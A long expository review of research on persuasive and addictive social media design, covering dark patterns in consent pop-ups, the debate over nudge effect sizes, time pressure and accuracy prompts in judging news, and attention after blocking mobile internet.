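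Someone who always used her phone as planned would have little reason to pay for a limit, so the demand for limits suggests that people expect to give in to temptation. The researchers put both results into their model and calculated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems.

That figure is more than twice the reduction from the limits, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. One reason for the gap may be that people set their limits too loosely. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones, and in the model, habit formation means that a lapse today increases use tomorrow.

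The effect varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Adjusting the sample to resemble the American population raised the estimate. The data come from 2020, before short videos spread across most platforms.

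This study estimates that people would avoid 31% of their use if they could follow their own plans. It measured whole apps, including web browsers, and did not vary any of their features, so how much of the 31% comes from autoplay, notifications or likes remains unknown. Critics often cite the study as evidence against persuasive design, but people also have trouble following their plans without recommender systems, for example when they struggle to exercise or save for retirement.

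### Counting the features

Researchers can also inspect the services themselves. AK EUROPA (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes a study by Laura Wiesböck and her colleagues for the chamber's Vienna branch. They reviewed the literature and drew up 55 questions about the addictive potential of social media, covering features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications that create false urgency. They then applied the questions to Instagram and TikTok and rated the answers with a traffic-light system. On each platform, they found at least 40 features that they classed as promoting addiction.

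A checklist like this makes claims about design easy to verify. Anyone can see whether autoplay is on by default, and a regulator could repeat the count a year later to see whether a company has changed anything. But the count assumes that each feature has the effect the literature attributes to it, and the evidence is much better for autoplay than for streaks. The count also cannot show how features combine. A service with five powerful features might keep people using it longer than one with 40 weak ones. Researchers could test the score by checking whether services with higher totals produce more use that people later regret.

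### The dispute over the word "addictive"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, argued in a statement on the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It added that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

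The first point is correct for the DSM-5, the main American psychiatric manual. But the manual does recognise gambling disorder, so an addiction need not involve a drug. On the second point, the experiments described here measured minutes of use, the timing of posts and reports of inattention, and did not diagnose anyone.

Research by the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood gives another reason to be careful with the word "addiction". They surveyed 1,204 American adults in two studies, the first of which recruited 380 Instagram users, according to Nautilus. They concluded that many users overestimate how addicted they are, and that most excessive use comes from habit. The label itself may do harm, Nature Asia (2025) reports, because it can lead people to blame both themselves and the platform more for their use. Baughan and colleagues also prefer the term "absorption", partly because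 the experience can be pleasant and restful.

Those who want to regulate these features can reply that their case does not depend on users having a diagnosable disorder. The Spanish authorities define addictive design as practices intended to make people use a service longer, more often or more intensively than they might choose "under less persuasive conditions". At the AK EUROPA event, Urs Buscke of the European consumer organisation BEUC argued that consumer protection is about safeguarding people's autonomy in making decisions. Even without a disorder, a person who regularly stays for an hour after meaning to stay for ten minutes has lost some control over her time.

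This reply answers the objection about books and television only if there is a way to tell addictive features from enjoyable ones. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if users would reject it when choosing in advance, even though they use it in the moment. By this test, a gripping novel is usually not addictive, because its readers are glad to have picked it up. The result for autoplay is mixed. After trying Netflix without it, about half the study participants wanted it back and about a third did not, so autoplay may be a convenience for some viewers and a problem for others.

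## How defaults, friction and deceptive layouts steer choices

Autoplay is a default, an option that takes effect if the user does nothing. Netflix switches it on, and viewers who dislike it have to find the setting and turn it off. Companies also use defaults to influence which feed people read, what data they give away and which subscriptions they keep paying for.

### Why people keep the default

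An employer that enrols new staff in a pension scheme unless they decline will usually end up with more members than one that offers the same scheme only to staff who apply. Psychologists attribute the difference to effort, implied endorsement and loss aversion.

To decline, staff have to find a form, read it and make a decision, and many put this off. They may also assume that the employer chose the default because it suits most people, and so treat it as advice. Loss aversion (the dislike of losing something), which may also keep streaks going, favours the default too. Staff already in the scheme see leaving as losing a pension, while those outside it see joining as losing part of their pay.

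These explanations lead to different predictions. If the default works because opting out takes effort, a one-click way out should weaken it. If people are following implied advice, the default should weaken when they distrust whoever set it. Loss aversion could keep it strong even if opting out were effortless and nobody trusted the employer.

Experiments on cookie pop-ups, which ask visitors to a website for permission to track them, suggest that effort alone can have a large effect. Christine Utz and colleagues tested different designs on more than 80,000 users, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the boxes were already ticked. Few people treat a website's tracking settings as advice, and they have had little time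 to grow attached to them, so most probably pressed whatever button removed the pop-up. Doing so counted as consent if the boxes were already ticked and as refusal if they were not.

### One click to accept, several to refuse

Friction is the effort or delay involved in an action, which an interface can increase or reduce. A company can get more people to agree by adding friction only to refusal.

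Suppose 100 people visit a website that tracks visitors who consent. Thirty do not mind being tracked, 40 would spend up to ten seconds to refuse, and 30 would spend up to a minute. If the "reject" button is next to "accept", 70 people refuse. If refusing takes 20 seconds, only 30 do. The delay raises consent from 30% to 70% without changing anyone's mind about tracking.

Nouwens and colleagues measured this effect with a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites people visited in their normal browsing. Forty people in the United States answered each of eight designs four times. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the page and by 23 points when it appeared as a banner. Participants could still refuse on a later page, but 93% of interactions never went beyond the first, and one participant felt that the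 pop-up had "forced them to accept".

Participants also reported whether their answers matched their ideal privacy settings. Eleven said no, and another 11 agreed only somewhat. Some blamed the design, while others did not know what their ideal settings were.

The sample of forty people was too small for a precise estimate, and most of them were young and had a university degree. The researchers expected such people to cope better than average with consent pop-ups. They also asked participants to answer according to their preferences, which may have made the participants more careful than usual.

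Unequal friction was common on real websites. When Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 pop-ups on popular British sites in 2019, half had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% made rejecting everything as easy as accepting it.

### What dark patterns act on

Colin Gray and colleagues sorted dark patterns into five strategies, which *Cookiescanner* (2023) lists as nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. These categories describe what the designer does, while the table groups common patterns by what they affect in the user.

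| Acts on | Examples | What happens to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A bright "accept" button beside a pale "decline"; a hard-to-find close button | She overlooks an option that is on the screen |
| Belief | A "free" trial that conceals a later charge; a question with a double negative | She misunderstands what she is agreeing to |
| Effort | A "reject" button on the second page; repeated requests | She knows what she wants but gives up |
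| Emotion | A countdown clock; a button reading "No, I don't care about my safety" | She acts to escape anxiety or shame |

Some designs belong in more than one row. A countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads creates a false belief as well as anxiety.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested such designs on representative samples of American consumers. In their first experiment, they offered people a dubious data-protection plan. One group could accept or decline, a second saw mild dark patterns, and a third had to get past more aggressive ones. Compared with the first group, people who saw the mild version were more than twice as likely to sign up, and those who saw the aggressive version were almost four times as likely. Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild version.

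The aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, but the mild one did not. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore do better with mild patterns, which are also harder for users and regulators to spot.

In the second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual patterns. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sign-ups. The most effective patterns misled people or wore them down, which is evidence against the theory that interfaces work mainly by hurrying them.

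Strahilevitz later studied whether people can protect themselves from dark patterns, working with Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, the team also wanted to know whether distraction makes these patterns more effective. In their experiment, several common patterns led people to give up private information even when their task was to protect as much of it as possible.

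### How people notice that something is wrong

These experiments measure what people choose but reveal little about their thinking. In *Dual-Process Model of Consumer Responses to Deceptive Patterns in E-Commerce*, Dang, Havinen and colleagues (2026) explored that thinking by interviewing 23 people who had just looked at screenshots of shopping and subscription pages.

The Dual Process Deceptive Pattern Response Model starts with what a user already knows about brands, websites and sales tricks. When she sees a deceptive page, its colours and layout may prompt a quick response before she has read the text. If something then conflicts with her expectations, she may slow down and examine the page. One participant expected a red button to mean "cancel" and was confused when the "back" button was red. Another wondered why a free trial offer gave no end date.

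A user who notices the mismatch may resist, give in because she is tired or short of time, or learn something that helps her next time. Dang and colleagues found that trust in familiar brands such as Microsoft and Amazon could make users slower to notice, while high stakes, as with flight tickets, could make them notice sooner. This fits Chaiken's idea that people keep thinking until they are confident enough for the decision at hand.

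The interviews can identify possible triggers but cannot show how often people notice deception. The screenshots were static, and the interviewers asked about manipulation, which may have prompted suspicions participants would not have had while shopping. Participants also could not report tricks they had missed. The researchers inferred quick or deliberate thinking from people's remarks and have not yet analysed their eye-tracking data. Testing their claim that each experience strengthens later resistance would require following the same people over time.

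The model also works better for some dark patterns than for others. Noticing a hidden charge may be enough to avoid it, but a user who notices that the "reject" option is three pages away still has to click through to it. Dang and colleagues cite a survey in which many people recognised deceptive designs and still felt influenced by them.

### The dispute over how strong nudges are

Claims that interfaces control people often draw on the much larger literature on nudges. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. This effect is nearly as large as the extra anger in Twitter's ranked feed (0.47).

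But researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies of nudges that work than of nudges that fail. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this, and the average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. A separate reply, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), also rejected the optimistic reading of the data.

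The reanalysis by Maier and colleagues leaves open whether nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults and differences in effort, work on average. These are the designs that matter most to the argument about interfaces. Their corrected average effect was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43. Maier and colleagues found strong evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information, and moderate evidence against one for reminders and similar assistance. Across all nudges, the evidence was almost evenly balanced between no average effect and some effect, although the paper's title is easy to misread as saying that nudges do not work.

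Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that one average hides very different effects. Most nudges may do almost nothing while a few do a great deal, but the statistical models cannot tell this apart from a literature in which researchers left many negative results unpublished. Replication Index calculates corrected averages of 0.26 under one model and 0.44 under another, using only the effects in the intended direction.

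Those averages are positive partly because of how they are calculated. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the positive ones average about 0.8 times the standard deviation. With the two models' estimated standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5, the positive effects would average about 0.24 and 0.40 even if nudges made no difference on average.

The variation still matters, especially for companies, which can A/B test hundreds of designs and keep the few that work best. Some of those designs will have done well by chance, but repeated testing should remove many of these. A ministry that picks a nudge in advance can expect something close to the average effect.

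In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the bias from selective publication by obtaining every trial run by two large "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people in the United States. Nudges raised take-up of the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

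Another weakness of the academic figure is that it averages results from different studies. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that such averages are often meaningless because they include invalid tests of the question and combine results that cannot sensibly be compared.

*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and efforts to build people's decision-making skills, covering 6,327 randomised trials and more than 9 million people. The average effect was also small, at 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 afterwards, and effects again varied widely.

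These results do not support the claim that interfaces generally control people. In the government trials, a nudge typically increased the number of people who acted from about 175 to 189 in every 1,000. An increase of that size is weak evidence of how any one person will respond, but on a service with 100 million users it would change what 1.4 million of them do.

The results also don't show that dark patterns are weak, because a nudge leaves the other options about as easy to choose as before, whereas obstruction makes them harder to choose. In the consent experiment, moving one button changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases. Interfaces seem to influence a choice most when people care little about it and changing it takes effort.

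### From purchases to public matters

The same mechanisms can affect which news people see. If an app opens on a ranked feed and keeps the chronological one in another tab, many users will read the ranked feed because it appears first. The app can strengthen this effect by returning to the ranked feed each time it opens. Someone who prefers the chronological feed, opens the app ten times a day and needs three seconds to switch would spend about three hours a year switching. Whenever she is tired or in a hurry, she reads the feed the company chose, even though she still prefers the other.

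The order of search results steers choices in a similar way. Reading the tenth result takes more effort than reading the first, and people may take a high position as a recommendation. That is often reasonable, since search engines try to put relevant pages first. In experiments published in 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed participants search results that favoured one candidate, and the participants' preferences moved towards that candidate. Some participants were Americans who knew little about the Australian candidates they were judging. Voters who already have a favourite may be much harder to sway.

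Evidence about consent and purchases applies best to decisions about settings and sources. Choosing a feed is like answering a cookie pop-up: it takes a click, people may not care much about the answer, and the company can make one answer easier to give. The evidence applies less well to judging whether a claim is true. The consent experiments measure only the click, whereas someone who clicks on a news feed still has to decide whether to believe what she sees. Moving a button cannot make her believe that the government will tax her pension, though it might keep her from seeing the government's denial.

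*Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) examined consent pop-ups from 300 news outlets and found dark patterns in all but three. This is strong evidence that news publishers steer readers' decisions about their data, but it does not show that readers who clicked "accept" then judged the articles less carefully.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) makes the theoretical argument that interventions that change only the choice environment are not designed to reach the beliefs that underlie behaviour. On that view, a default could change which news source someone opens first without changing her opinion of a party she has supported for years.

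Mistakes about public matters may also be harder to notice. A shopper who falls for a "free" trial eventually finds a charge on her bank statement, which gives her the kind of mismatch Dang and colleagues describe. Someone whose feed keeps reverting has no such record of the reporting she missed.

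## Do online settings make people judge by mental shortcuts?

Defaults and friction influence which posts reach readers, and the critics' third claim is about how readers then judge those posts. The hypothesis is that speed, distraction and social cues make readers less able or willing to examine a claim, so they rely on mental shortcuts, known as heuristic processing.

If the woman on the bus sees the pension claim in her feed, while her twin sees it on a plain page with ten minutes to spare, the hypothesis predicts that the woman will judge the claim less by what it says, and more by the eleven thousand likes and the cousin's name, than her twin will.

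Several results would count against this. If the twin did just as badly, the more likely problem would be that neither knows much about pensions. If the woman did worse but gave the cues no extra weight, the feed would have made her judgement noisier without pushing her towards shortcuts. And if the feed made her doubt true and false claims equally, it would have made her less trusting without changing how well she tells them apart.

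### Measuring truth discernment

Most experiments measure truth discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines people accept minus the percentage of false ones they accept. Suppose people accept 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, so their discernment is 30 points. If they accept 45% and 30% in a different setting, their discernment halves to 15 points, even though they accept no more false headlines. If they instead accept 45% and 15%, they have become more sceptical, but their discernment is still 30 points.

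The look of a social media post seems to affect how sceptical readers are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of experiments on news judgements, found that people were more sceptical of headlines in a social media format, with a picture and an opening sentence, than of headlines in plain text. Showing the source made no significant difference to how sceptical people were or how well they told true news from false, which counts somewhat against the idea that readers rely heavily on familiar names.

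Discernment is also an indirect measure of how people think. A careful reader with bad information can score poorly, and someone who believes whatever a good newspaper prints can score well. To test this directly, researchers would vary the strength of the arguments and the cues separately, as Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman did with their examination proposal. They would then check whether a feed changes the weight people give to each. The news experiments mostly use headlines, which contain hardly any argument.

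### Less time to think

In 2020 Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook asked people to judge headlines twice. Participants first had to answer within seven seconds while doing another mental task, according to Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. They could then take as long as they liked to revise their answers. The revised answers were more accurate, mainly because people believed fewer false headlines. Accuracy improved both for headlines that suited people's politics and for those that did not, so the extra thought did not simply help them defend their own side.

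Sultan and colleagues tested time pressure without the second task. They showed 760 Americans 32 headlines, half of them false, and gave about half the participants six seconds per headline. Participants without a time limit judged 72.7% of headlines correctly, compared with 69.6% for those with the limit. Because half the headlines were true, discernment is twice the percentage correct minus 100, so it fell from about 45 points to 39. Time pressure made people worse at judging both true and false headlines but did not change their general tendency to call headlines false.

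The loss was small, but the time pressure was also mild. In a pilot study with no time limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds. The woman on the bus judged and shared the post in four seconds, so her loss might be larger.

Sultan and colleagues also found that familiarity and political fit continued to influence people under time pressure. This finding is not enough to support the hypothesis that such cues have more influence when people have less time.

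Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) studied this question outside the laboratory in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. For two weeks, 110 students in Germany received three news items a day on their phones. Each item was an original report, an AI paraphrase or a version into which GPT-4 had inserted false information. Sometimes the item disappeared after seven seconds, but participants could take as long as they liked to judge it.

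The time limit raised the perceived accuracy of false items by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and made no significant difference for true ones. The gap in perceived accuracy between true and false items shrank by about a quarter. Participants' willingness to share did not detectably change.

This study is closer to ordinary phone use than the others, but its two conditions differed in more than reading time. People with no time limit could still see the item next to the questions, while those with a limit had to answer from memory. This may explain part of the result.

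### Thinking about whether to share

A feed also invites people to act on each post, for example by sharing it. In *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023) tested whether merely being asked about sharing affects how people judge accuracy. They showed political and COVID-19 headlines to 3,157 Americans. Some judged only whether the headlines were accurate, while others also said whether they would share them.

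According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, people were 35% worse at telling true from false when asked about sharing first, and 18% worse when asked about it second. For example, a discernment score of 30 points would drop to 19.5 and 24.6 points respectively.

This may be because people adjusted their accuracy ratings to match what they had said about sharing, or because the thought of sharing distracted them. In *Social media*, a commentary published with the study, the psychologist Valerie Reyna (2023) concludes that the findings favour distraction. She adds that people had not lost the ability to recognise false headlines, since they did better when they were not asked about sharing.

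The experiment had no scrolling feed or deadline, so it isolates one feature of social media, being asked about sharing. But one group answered two questions and the other answered only one, and any second question might have distracted people to some extent. Asking a third group how surprising each headline was, as its second question, would show whether the sharing question distracts people more than another question does.

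These experiments measure effects that may last only a moment. To look for a broader pattern, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tracked Americans' use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram during the 2020 election and the pandemic, and repeatedly asked them whether claims from widely shared stories were true. People who spent more time on these platforms were no worse at telling true claims from false ones. This counts against a large, general loss of judgement among heavy users. It is weaker evidence about how people judge claims in a feed, because participants judged these claims in a survey.

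### Reminders about accuracy

If people share falsehoods because they are not thinking about accuracy, a reminder should help. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, express this inattention account as a formula. For a post with three relevant features, it looks like this:

U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂P + a₃β₃S

U is how much someone expects to gain from sharing the post. F is 1 if the post is false, P is 1 if it suits her politics, and S is 1 if it will please her friends. Each β measures how much she cares about the corresponding feature. Each a is 1 if she is thinking about that feature and 0 if not. Her attention is too limited to cover all the features.

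Suppose the woman on the bus cares most about accuracy, with β₁ = 3, β₂ = 1.5 and β₃ = 1. If she considered all three features of the false pension claim, the total would be −3 + 1.5 + 1 = −0.5, and she would probably not share it. But if she can think of only two features at once, and the feed draws her attention to politics and her cousin, the total is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and she shares it. A reminder can change her decision by changing which features she considers, without changing how much she cares about each one.

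Pennycook, Epstein, Mosleh and their co-authors tested this account in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021). Dizikes summarises the results in *On social media, most people do care about accurate news* (2021). In the first experiment, people would consider sharing 37.4% of the false headlines that suited their politics, although they rated only 18.2% of such headlines as accurate.

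In another experiment, half the participants first judged the accuracy of one non-political headline. They then said they would share 34% of true headlines and 22% of false ones, compared with 33% and 28% among the other participants. Judging accuracy first therefore raised sharing discernment, the gap between the two rates, from 5 percentage points to 12. An early version of the paper, *Understanding and reducing the spread of misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2019), reports that asking people how funny a headline was had no such effect.

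The team also sent an accuracy question to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable sites. Over the next 24 hours, these users shared links to slightly better sources. In the early version of the paper, their average quality score rose 1.9% from a baseline of 0.34, on a scale where the *New York Times* scores 0.93. Many users may never have opened the message, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger. The users did not know they were in a study, so they were probably not trying to please the researchers.

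Later evidence suggests that accuracy reminders have a small effect. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 of their group's relevant experiments from 2017 to 2020, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, reminders lowered the average willingness to share false headlines from 34.1 to 30.9. Willingness to share true ones hardly changed, rising from 39.6 to 40.4. Pennycook and Rand describe this as a 10% fall in false sharing and a 72% increase in discernment, the gap between true and false headlines. The second figure is much larger because that gap was originally only 5.5 points.

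Other tests have been less encouraging:

- Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated an experiment on COVID-19 headlines in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions* (2021). They found no effect among the first 701 participants. After they recruited 882 more, a small one appeared.
- FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in a database of replications, records mixed results for that attempt and for another one in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States.
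- In an experiment with 40 pupils, *Good news or bad news* found that a reminder made high school students less willing to share true and false headlines alike. It did not improve their discernment.

Researchers who disagreed about whether reminders to consider accuracy work for American conservatives pooled 21 experiments in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They analysed the data in 70 ways, and in every analysis the reminders made conservatives better at favouring true news over false news when deciding what to share. The effect differed significantly in size between conservatives and liberals in half of the analyses.

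The wording of the questions may also exaggerate the gap between what people believe and what they share. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, the study that Roozenbeek's team repeated, asked one group whether a claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge" and another whether they would "consider sharing" it. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (Bell and Buchner, 2024) found that people distinguished better between true and false claims when the sharing question also included "to the best of your knowledge". Pennycook and Rand could reply that this phrase reminds people to think about accuracy.

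Reminders may also affect sharing without affecting trust. *Trust issues*, a study of adolescents, found that a reminder improved older participants' decisions about which websites to share but had no effect on which sources they trusted. The critics' claim is about how people judge, so experiments on sharing only partly support it.

### Rival explanations for false sharing

The woman on the bus could have shared a false claim for several reasons, and each one suggests a different remedy.

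| Explanation | Why she shares the claim | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | She never asks herself whether it is true | A reminder about accuracy |
| Lack of knowledge | She thinks it is true | Information about pensions |
| Partisan motivation | It damages a party she dislikes | Less hostility towards that party |
| Social rewards | She expects her friends to like it | Different rewards for sharing |
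| Habit | She shares much of what she sees | A change in her routine or its rewards |

Pennycook and colleagues examined why people share false headlines in an experiment with 710 people. Participants who had to rate each headline's accuracy before deciding whether to share it were willing to share about 15% of the false ones, compared with about 30% among the other participants. The researchers attributed this difference, about half of the sharing, to inattention. They estimated that about a third of the sharing came from people believing the headlines, and the remaining 16% or so from people sharing headlines they knew were false.

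The estimate for inattention may be too high. Someone who has just told a researcher that a story is false may be too embarrassed to say she would share it anyway, and the calculation would count her as inattentive. A single reminder avoids most of this embarrassment, and in the meta-analysis reminders reduced false sharing by only 10%. But the effect may also be small because one reminder doesn't hold people's attention through a long list of headlines.

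The results on plausibility more clearly support inattention as the explanation. Across 15 experiments, Pennycook and Rand found that reminders reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated least plausible. A reminder should not affect someone who knowingly shares a false story, or help someone who has thought about the story and still believes it.

Partisanship affects what people share. In the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, people were more willing to share false headlines that suited their politics (37.4%) than true ones that did not (24.0%). When they judged accuracy, a headline's truth mattered far more than its politics. Reminders about accuracy also had a larger effect on headlines that suited people's politics, which suggests that partisans often overlooked accuracy rather than deliberately ignoring it.

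Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested partisan hostility and inattention in the same experiment in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*. Participants played a money game with an invented partner from the opposing party, who gave them either $8 or nothing in each round. Some then received an accuracy reminder. Playing with a generous partner reduced hostility by about 0.15 standard deviations but did not measurably improve sharing discernment among the 785 participants in the main analysis. The reminder raised discernment by 0.14 points on a six-point scale.

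Neither result is conclusive. A brief game with a stranger can hardly undo years of political hostility, and the game changed people's feelings only slightly. The benefit of the reminder disappeared when Calianos and colleagues followed their original plan and included people who do not share political news. It also lost statistical significance after they corrected for the number of tests.

Social rewards also affect what people share. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* reports six experiments with 951 people in which participants shared a higher proportion of true information when social approval depended on truth. This suggests that ordinary likes, which do not depend on truth, contribute to people sharing false information. But rewarding truth also reminds people to think about it, so the experiments do not fully separate the effect of social rewards from that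 of inattention.

Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood argued in 2023 that much false sharing is habitual. In their experiments, people with stronger sharing habits distinguished less between true and false headlines. They were also more willing to share stories that conflicted with their politics, which partisan motivation does not easily explain. Habitual sharers may differ from other people in many ways, so the comparison alone cannot show that habit made them careless. The researchers also found that people rewarded for sharing accurately continued to do so after the rewards stopped.

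### Unread links and like counts

S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed a very large collection of links on Facebook and found that most shares came without a click on the link. This is strong evidence that those sharers processed little of the article's content and did not weigh its arguments, unless they had read it elsewhere. It does not show that Facebook caused the problem, since newspaper readers also repeat headlines without reading the story.

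A headline in a feed usually comes with a count of likes or shares. Shevchenko and colleagues cite evidence that high counts make people less likely to scrutinise dubious stories and more likely to endorse them. Mihai Avram and colleagues tested this with Fakey, a game that imitates a news feed. It showed real articles with randomly chosen counts, and players could like, share or fact-check each article. When the counts were high, players were more likely to like or share articles from unreliable sources and less likely to fact-check them.

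Because the counts were random, they carried no information about the articles, so this is good evidence that counts can mislead people. However, the game recorded players' actions but not their beliefs. It also had no slower version for comparison, so it cannot show that a feed makes people rely on counts more than they otherwise would.

People seem reluctant to admit that the number of supporters persuades them. Garcia-Marques and Loureiro, in *A Cognitive Toolbox for Persuasion*, asked 50 people in Portugal what would make a petition convincing. About 80% chose the quality of its arguments, but only 38% chose a large number of signatures. Participants were more likely to choose signatures when thinking about convincing others than when thinking about themselves.

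Shopping experiments come closer to testing whether people rely more on cues when conditions are difficult. In *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2025), 601 people chose between a blender with better features and one with a better-known brand, or put off the decision. When the descriptions were in an easily legible font, 24.2% chose the better-known brand, compared with 35.1% when the font was hard to read.

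Another of their experiments shows that the effect depends on the question. When people were asked which toaster they would buy, 19.9% chose the recommended one if the text was easy to read, compared with 40.4% if it was hard to read. When they were asked which toaster had better features, 9.9% chose it with the easy text and 15.9% with the hard text, a difference that could be due to chance. Cues may therefore matter more when people choose what they like than when they look for a correct answer. If that also applies to news, a distracting feed should affect what people share more than what they think is true. However, none of these experiments used a news feed, and a hard-to-read font is different from a short deadline.

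### Does the mind have two ways of thinking?

Some psychologists object that the hypothesis relies on a mistaken view of the mind. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue that dual-process theories treat speed, ease, lack of intention and lack of awareness as occurring together, although they often occur separately. An experienced driver, for instance, steers intentionally with almost no effort. If they are right, researchers cannot conclude that someone judged a post without control or awareness just because she judged it quickly.

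Wim De Neys questions the assumption that good answers need slow thought. He and his colleagues have found that many people who solve a reasoning problem correctly after deliberation had already found the answer intuitively. Sultan's time-pressure results fit this view. Participants still judged 69.6% of headlines correctly with only six seconds for each, so most of their ability did not depend on having more time.

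Critics of online services can reply that their hypothesis does not need two separate kinds of thinking. Petty and Cacioppo already treated elaboration as a continuum. The critics need only show that people give a claim's content less weight when they have less time or attention, whatever mental process produces the judgement. This version is easier to defend but harder to prove, because instead of calling every quick decision "System 1" and assuming it was a bad one, researchers have to measure directly how much weight people give to content and cues.

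### When shortcuts work

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raises a different objection, that a shortcut can be accurate if it suits the environment where people use it. He calls this "ecological rationality". A simple rule can even outperform a more complicated one by ignoring misleading information. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts could protect people from some effects of time pressure.

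On this view, the problem may lie in the cues rather than in people's reliance on them. Suppose someone believes a claim only if it has more than 10,000 likes. On one platform, 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones reach that number, so her rule gives her a discernment of 40 points with almost no effort. Then some accounts start buying likes, and the ranking begins to favour posts that make people angry. Now 60% of true claims and 55% of false ones pass 10,000 likes, so her discernment falls to 5 points even though she still uses the same rule.

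Experiments on time pressure cannot detect this problem because they vary how long people have to think but keep the cues the same. Researchers would need to measure how well likes, familiar names and high rankings predict whether a claim is true on real platforms, and whether that changes over time.

Defenders of the original hypothesis can answer that hurried people are also less likely to notice when a cue is no longer reliable. But slowing people down would help only if they used the time to check something more reliable than the number of likes.

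## Effects on attention, political knowledge and attitudes over weeks and months

The critics' fourth claim is that repeated use reduces deliberation outside the feed as well as in it. Most experiments on judging headlines last a few minutes, but testing this claim takes weeks or years. Deliberation is hard to measure over such long periods, so researchers usually measure something related: how well people sustain attention, what they know about public affairs, or what they believe and feel about politics.

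Attention, political knowledge and attitudes can move in different directions. If the woman on the bus deleted her apps, she might concentrate better, know less about the pension debate and dislike the governing party as much as before.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

The most direct evidence on attention comes from an experiment reported in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025). Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. About half, chosen at random, started at once. The others served as a control group for two weeks before starting.

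Participants took a five-minute test before and after. They saw a series of pictures and had to press a key for every city, which made up 90% of the pictures, but not for mountains. The researchers scored the test with d′, a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of cities for which a person presses the key, F is the share of mountains for which they press it by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The average score rose from 2.75 to 2.91 in the group without mobile internet and fell from 2.85 to 2.81 in the control group. For someone who presses the key for 98% of the cities, the first group's rise means pressing it by mistake for about 20% of the mountains instead of 24%.

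The gain was 0.24 standard deviations of the change in individual scores, and the control group gained 0.28 when it later received the intervention. Castelo and colleagues compare the size of the effect to about ten years of age-related decline. Practice is an unlikely explanation, because the control group took the test twice before the intervention without improving.

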